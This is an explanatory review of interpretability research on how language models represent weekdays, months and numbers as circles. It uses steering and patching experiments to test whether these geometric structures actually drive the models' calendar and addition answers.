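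Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues. The response was again step-like when they steered the weekday token at layer 2 and smooth when they steered the answer position at layer 28. Both the layer and the token changed, so the difference can't be attributed to depth alone. The change of token was hard to avoid because steering the weekday token produced the right answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22, while steering the answer position never did so before layer 18.

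The two studies are therefore compatible. Late in the model, a point between two centroids can translate almost directly into a mixture of two output probabilities, so the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found there are not evidence that earlier layers treat the position between two days as meaningful.

To test whether the seven steps merely reflect the seven weekday words in the vocabulary, Gupta and colleagues removed the logits of all weekday tokens before calculating the output probabilities. The effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

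### Does the ring encode the time of day?

Engels and colleagues argued that the weekday circle is continuous because phrases such as "early morning" and "late evening" shift a day's activation towards the day before or after. If time advanced around the circle at a constant rate, each day would cover about 51 degrees, with its first and last hours about 26 degrees on either side of its centre.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times and all seven days. The shifts were in the expected directions but were at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between the average activations for different hours (99.8 per cent) fell outside the weekday plane.

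They then tested whether the small shifts affect the model's own estimate of the time. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated an average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. At each layer from 2 to 28, they moved the activation at the weekday token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. For comparison, they moved it the same distance in two other directions. One was the difference between late and early times, with its component along the ring removed, and the other was a random direction perpendicular to the ring.

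| Direction of steering | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to half a day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Late minus early, off the ring | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |
| Random, perpendicular to the ring | less than 0.03 hours |

Half the distance between two days would correspond to 12 hours on a continuous ring, but steering by that amount moved the prediction by little more than a minute. This is the best-controlled steering experiment on the weekday ring. A push of the same size at the same token along the late–early direction did change the predicted hour, so the null result is not due to a weak intervention or an insensitive measure. The random direction shows that size alone does not produce the change. Positions between days may still encode something else.

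A model that is uncertain whether the day is Monday or Wednesday might place its activation between the two. Gupta and colleagues varied the wording of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and read the activation at the final full stop. As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when the wording made one day certain. When the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

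They also looked for activations on the arcs in 32,799 excerpts of web text that end with the name of a day. Activations for the same day had a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, which made the arcs seem well populated because neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. To remove the effect of context, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven separate clusters. Context mostly moves the whole ring without turning it, so a plot of raw activations can suggest a continuous ring even if each context has only seven separate points.

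Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Earlier work found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, but it is unclear what causes these regions or how reliably they identify natural activations. The logits of weekday tokens account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern. The high sensitivity between days might also be specific to the spline, since another curve through the same centroids would cross different points. They argue that it is still relevant to anyone who interprets or steers along a fitted curve.

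The one ring they studied in detail represents a concept with only seven values, so it may be unusually likely to look discrete. They leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. The number lists of Sarfati and colleagues would be another good test. An experimenter could fit the curve to means of 300, 400 and so on, steer along it at an early layer, and check whether the response is as smooth near 350, where real prompts exist, as near the fitted values.

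## Circles that are present but not used in the computation

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months but doesn't use it for calendar arithmetic. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and only later converts 14 into February, rather than turning August's position halfway round the circle.

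The model's mistakes are some evidence of this. The researchers asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with every starting month and offsets of one to 24 months. If the model used a circle to compute the answer, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. But the model answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, and only 55 per cent when the count passed December. Longer offsets explain only part of the gap. Among questions that pass December with offsets of at most twelve months, the published figures imply that the model got about two thirds right. This evidence is weak on its own, because Llama 3 8B got almost all month questions right in the study by Engels and colleagues, who worded them differently and counted only month names as answers.

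### Where the month and the offset meet

Feucht and colleagues used whole-state patching on weekday problems to find roughly which layers handle each step. Patching the token that names the day stops working after layers 15 to 17. The offset reaches the final token at about layer 15. Copying the final token's activation at that layer from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" makes the model answer Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81 per cent of the time. After about layer 18, the same patch transfers the complete answer.

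The researchers then used DAS to find separate subspaces at the final token for the starting month, the offset and the answer. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. They scored each subspace by the share of held-out patches that produced the predicted answer. Just before the multilayer perceptron of layer 18, eight-dimensional subspaces scored 93 per cent for the starting month and 97.5 per cent for the offset. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while a subspace for the answer scored 85 per cent. Weekdays and hours showed the same pattern. DAS can inflate effects and find unused pathways, but whole-state patching, which involves no training, points to the same layer.

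Feucht and colleagues repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues and found the circle of starting months at the month's own token throughout the model. At the final token, they could not reliably find the answer's circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer was available. This makes the final token the wrong place for a rotation around the circle of months. However, the probe searches only the five leading principal components, so it could miss a circle in directions of lower variance.

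### A sum of 14 in a question about months

Patching between tasks gives much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues combined the 16-dimensional answer subspace for addition with the eight-dimensional one for months. They copied the part of the activation in the combined subspace from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered February. For sums up to 24, the patch produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. The patch also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40 per cent accuracy.

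The reverse patch shows what the model computes in the month question. Copying the same subspace from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, the patch gave the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Questions with the same answer also led to different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March. These are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so a position on that circle could not have distinguished them.

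The reverse patch also revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of the month questions that the model got wrong. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, such as 30 into June when asked for twenty months after October.

The study includes no random-subspace control for these patches, but one is hardly necessary. A random subspace of 24 dimensions would carry about 0.6 per cent of the first-order effect, and there is no reason to expect it to produce 14 in particular. The researchers also trained each subspace within a single task, so success across tasks is evidence that it generalises.

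### Steering with circles from plain addition

Feucht and colleagues next looked for circles with the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used in their number helix. They trained two linear probes for each period T on the final token of prompts such as "8+5=", one to predict sin(2π(a + b)/T) and the other to predict cos(2π(a + b)/T). The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes, without further training, also revealed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

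Steering changes what these probes read:

1. For each period, the experimenters read the current sine ŝ and cosine ĉ from the activation and calculate the radius r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²).
2. They choose a target sum n′. For "four months after March", the original sum is 7, and a target of 6 should change the answer from July to June.
3. They move the activation along the two probe directions until the probes read αr sin(2πn′/T) and αr cos(2πn′/T).

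They steered weekdays with periods 2, 5 and 10, and months with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Averaged over all prompts, steering at layer 18 moved the model's answers to the intended day or month, although the probes had not been trained on calendar questions.

The scaling factor α was 10, so the steered point lay ten times as far from the centre as the original one. On the circle with period 10, turning from 7 to 6 at the natural radius r moves the activation by 0.62r. With α = 10, the same change moves it by 9.2r, or 15 times as far. Steering therefore shows that later layers can respond to these planes, but it does not show that the planes' natural values are enough to set the month. Feucht and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the large factor. They also found that steering mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked for most targets with "seven months after January".

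The researchers report no comparison with random probes or with random edits of equal length. The results for different targets partly make up for this. On each circle, every target requires an edit of between 9r and 11r in the same plane, yet different targets produce different months, which could not happen if the effect depended only on the edit's size. The more important missing control is steering with other periods, such as 7 or 12. The researchers trained probes for every whole-number period up to 150, so they could run this comparison without training new ones.

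Weekdays raise another problem because they have no standard numbering. When the researchers patched between tasks, the model behaved as if Monday were 5. For steering, they set Saturday to 0 because this worked most consistently, and say they have no good explanation for it. The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the days from Saturday to the following Friday are 10 to 16. Their last digits are 0 to 6, and periods 2, 5 and 10 encode only the last digit.

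### Twenty-eight neurons

Removing neurons avoids the oversized edits. Feucht and colleagues projected the output vector of each neuron in the layer-18 perceptron onto the answer subspace for addition. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, had vectors that kept more than 40 per cent of their length. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, after they set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The calendar and clock questions use offsets of at most one full cycle.

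| Task | No change | 28 neurons removed | All others removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |

The control in the last column is demanding because it removes about 500 times as many neurons and still does much less damage. It also shows that the calendar questions depend on the neurons that perform plain addition.

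Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at one of the six periods. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane, where their outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum modulo that period. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the vectors in the period-5 and period-10 planes both point to 2. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours. The model therefore does compute with circles, but their periods come from the decimal system rather than the calendar.

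### Why patches on the input circle succeed

Engels and colleagues described the circles of days and months as the "fundamental unit of computation" in calendar tasks. Their patches are consistent with the new results but do not establish this claim. The patches overwrote the day or month at its own token in early layers, before the model had combined it with the offset. Replacing August with March there changes the answer whether later layers rotate around a circle, add the offset to the month's number or look the answer up in a table. The two studies agree on the layers at which such patches stop working.

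Llama therefore uses the input circle. The circle's plane was almost enough for later layers to identify the day or month in the prompt, even with the rest of the activation averaged out. Llama must then turn that information into a number, but the cross-task patches do not show how. The answer's circle, which Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, appears at the final token after the addition, so smooth movement around it is evidence about how the model expresses its answer, not about how it calculated it.

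The studies also used different models. Engels and colleagues patched Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and do not claim that the mechanism is general. There is some reason to expect it in the other two, because *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both, and moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number as intended. But that study was about numbers, so Mistral could still rotate its circle of months.

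### Geometric overlap and causal effect

Even for plain arithmetic, a visible circle may be a poor guide to what controls the answer. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied addition and subtraction in Gemma 4 12B. They used DAS to train a 22-dimensional subspace of the model's 3,840-dimensional activations at layer 43 and the last prompt token. Patching in this subspace's values from another problem made the model write that problem's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

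They then measured how much of the circles with decimal periods lies inside this causal subspace. Let the columns of R be an orthonormal basis for the causal subspace and those of F an orthonormal basis for the plane of a circle. The containment of F in R is

κ = ‖RᵀF‖² / k_F

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and k_F is the dimension of F, which is 2 for a plane. Containment is 1 if the plane lies entirely inside the causal subspace and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Its chance value, the average for a random k-dimensional subspace, is k/d, whatever the dimension of F.

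Containment was consistently above chance but far from complete. For a causal test, Juan and colleagues ordered the directions of the causal subspace by how closely they align with the Fourier subspace, which combines the circles of all periods. They then patched more and more of these directions, starting from either the most or the least aligned. They also steered with the Fourier directions and compared Gemma with Llama 3.1 8B.

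| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the causal subspace | 16 | 22 |
| Chance overlap, k/d | 0.39% | 0.57% |
| Average overlap of the 11 most aligned directions | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Share of the full effect from these 11 directions | 84% | 23% |
| Share from the remaining directions | little | 7% |
| Steering makes the intended value the top prediction | 52% | about 5% |

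The overlap is about 34 times that of a random subspace in Llama and 4.5 times in Gemma. Steering with these directions often works in Llama, but in Gemma its success rate stays near chance at every layer and position that Juan and colleagues tested. Anyone who measured only the overlap would have concluded that both models use the circles to produce their answers.

In Gemma, the two sets of eleven directions produce 23 and 7 per cent of the causal effect when patched separately, but all of it when patched together. This is partly because only a completely correct number counts, so a patch that changes one of two digits scores nothing. The percentages are also relative to the effect of a trained subspace, which may itself be inflated. The researchers do not report steering with random directions of equal length. Such a control would help to interpret the 52 per cent steering result in Llama,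 but the 5 per cent in Gemma would be low whatever the control showed.

A second measurement separates geometry from causal effect even more clearly. Gemma writes numbers digit by digit, and its last step uses nine dimensions to tell the ten digits apart. Juan and colleagues measured how much of different 22-dimensional subspaces lies in these nine. For text addition, their ratios correspond to these shares:

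| Subspace | Share in the nine digit dimensions |
|---|---|
| Trained with DAS | 9.8% |
| Principal components, untrained | 5.3% |
| Random, within the span of the leading principal components | 5.6% |
| Random, within the whole activation space (expected) | 0.23% |

A random subspace drawn from the leading components overlaps with the digit dimensions 24 times as much as one drawn from the whole space. The large overlap reflects where activations vary. When the model only had to repeat a single digit, patching either random subspace never produced the intended digit, while patching the DAS subspace trained on addition did so in 49 per cent of cases. Juan and colleagues sensibly used random subspaces from this high-variance region as the zero point for their causal comparisons between text and images.

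A small overlap can also account for almost all of the effect. Less than a tenth of the trained subspace lies in the digit dimensions, but removing that part reduced the success of the addition patch from 83 to 1 per cent. Removing a random nine-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 63 per cent.

### An effect that arrives one token later

A subspace can also look unused because the experimenter measures the wrong token. Juan and colleagues split Gemma's causal subspace into nine dimensions that overlap with the digit dimensions and thirteen that are perpendicular to them. Although the thirteen clearly encoded the number, patching them alone gave the other problem's complete answer in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases.

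The researchers then patched the two parts from different problems, for example the nine dimensions from a problem whose answer is 52 and the thirteen from one whose answer is 57. The model still gave the first digit an average probability of 0.965, compared with 0.963 when both parts came from the same problem. But it wrote the answer to the second problem, here 57, in 69 per cent of cases, compared with only 9 per cent when the thirteen dimensions came from an unrelated number.

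The thirteen dimensions therefore have little influence on the digit Gemma is about to output, but they largely determine the one after it. Before concluding that a circle is unused, an experimenter should check every later token that could depend on it.
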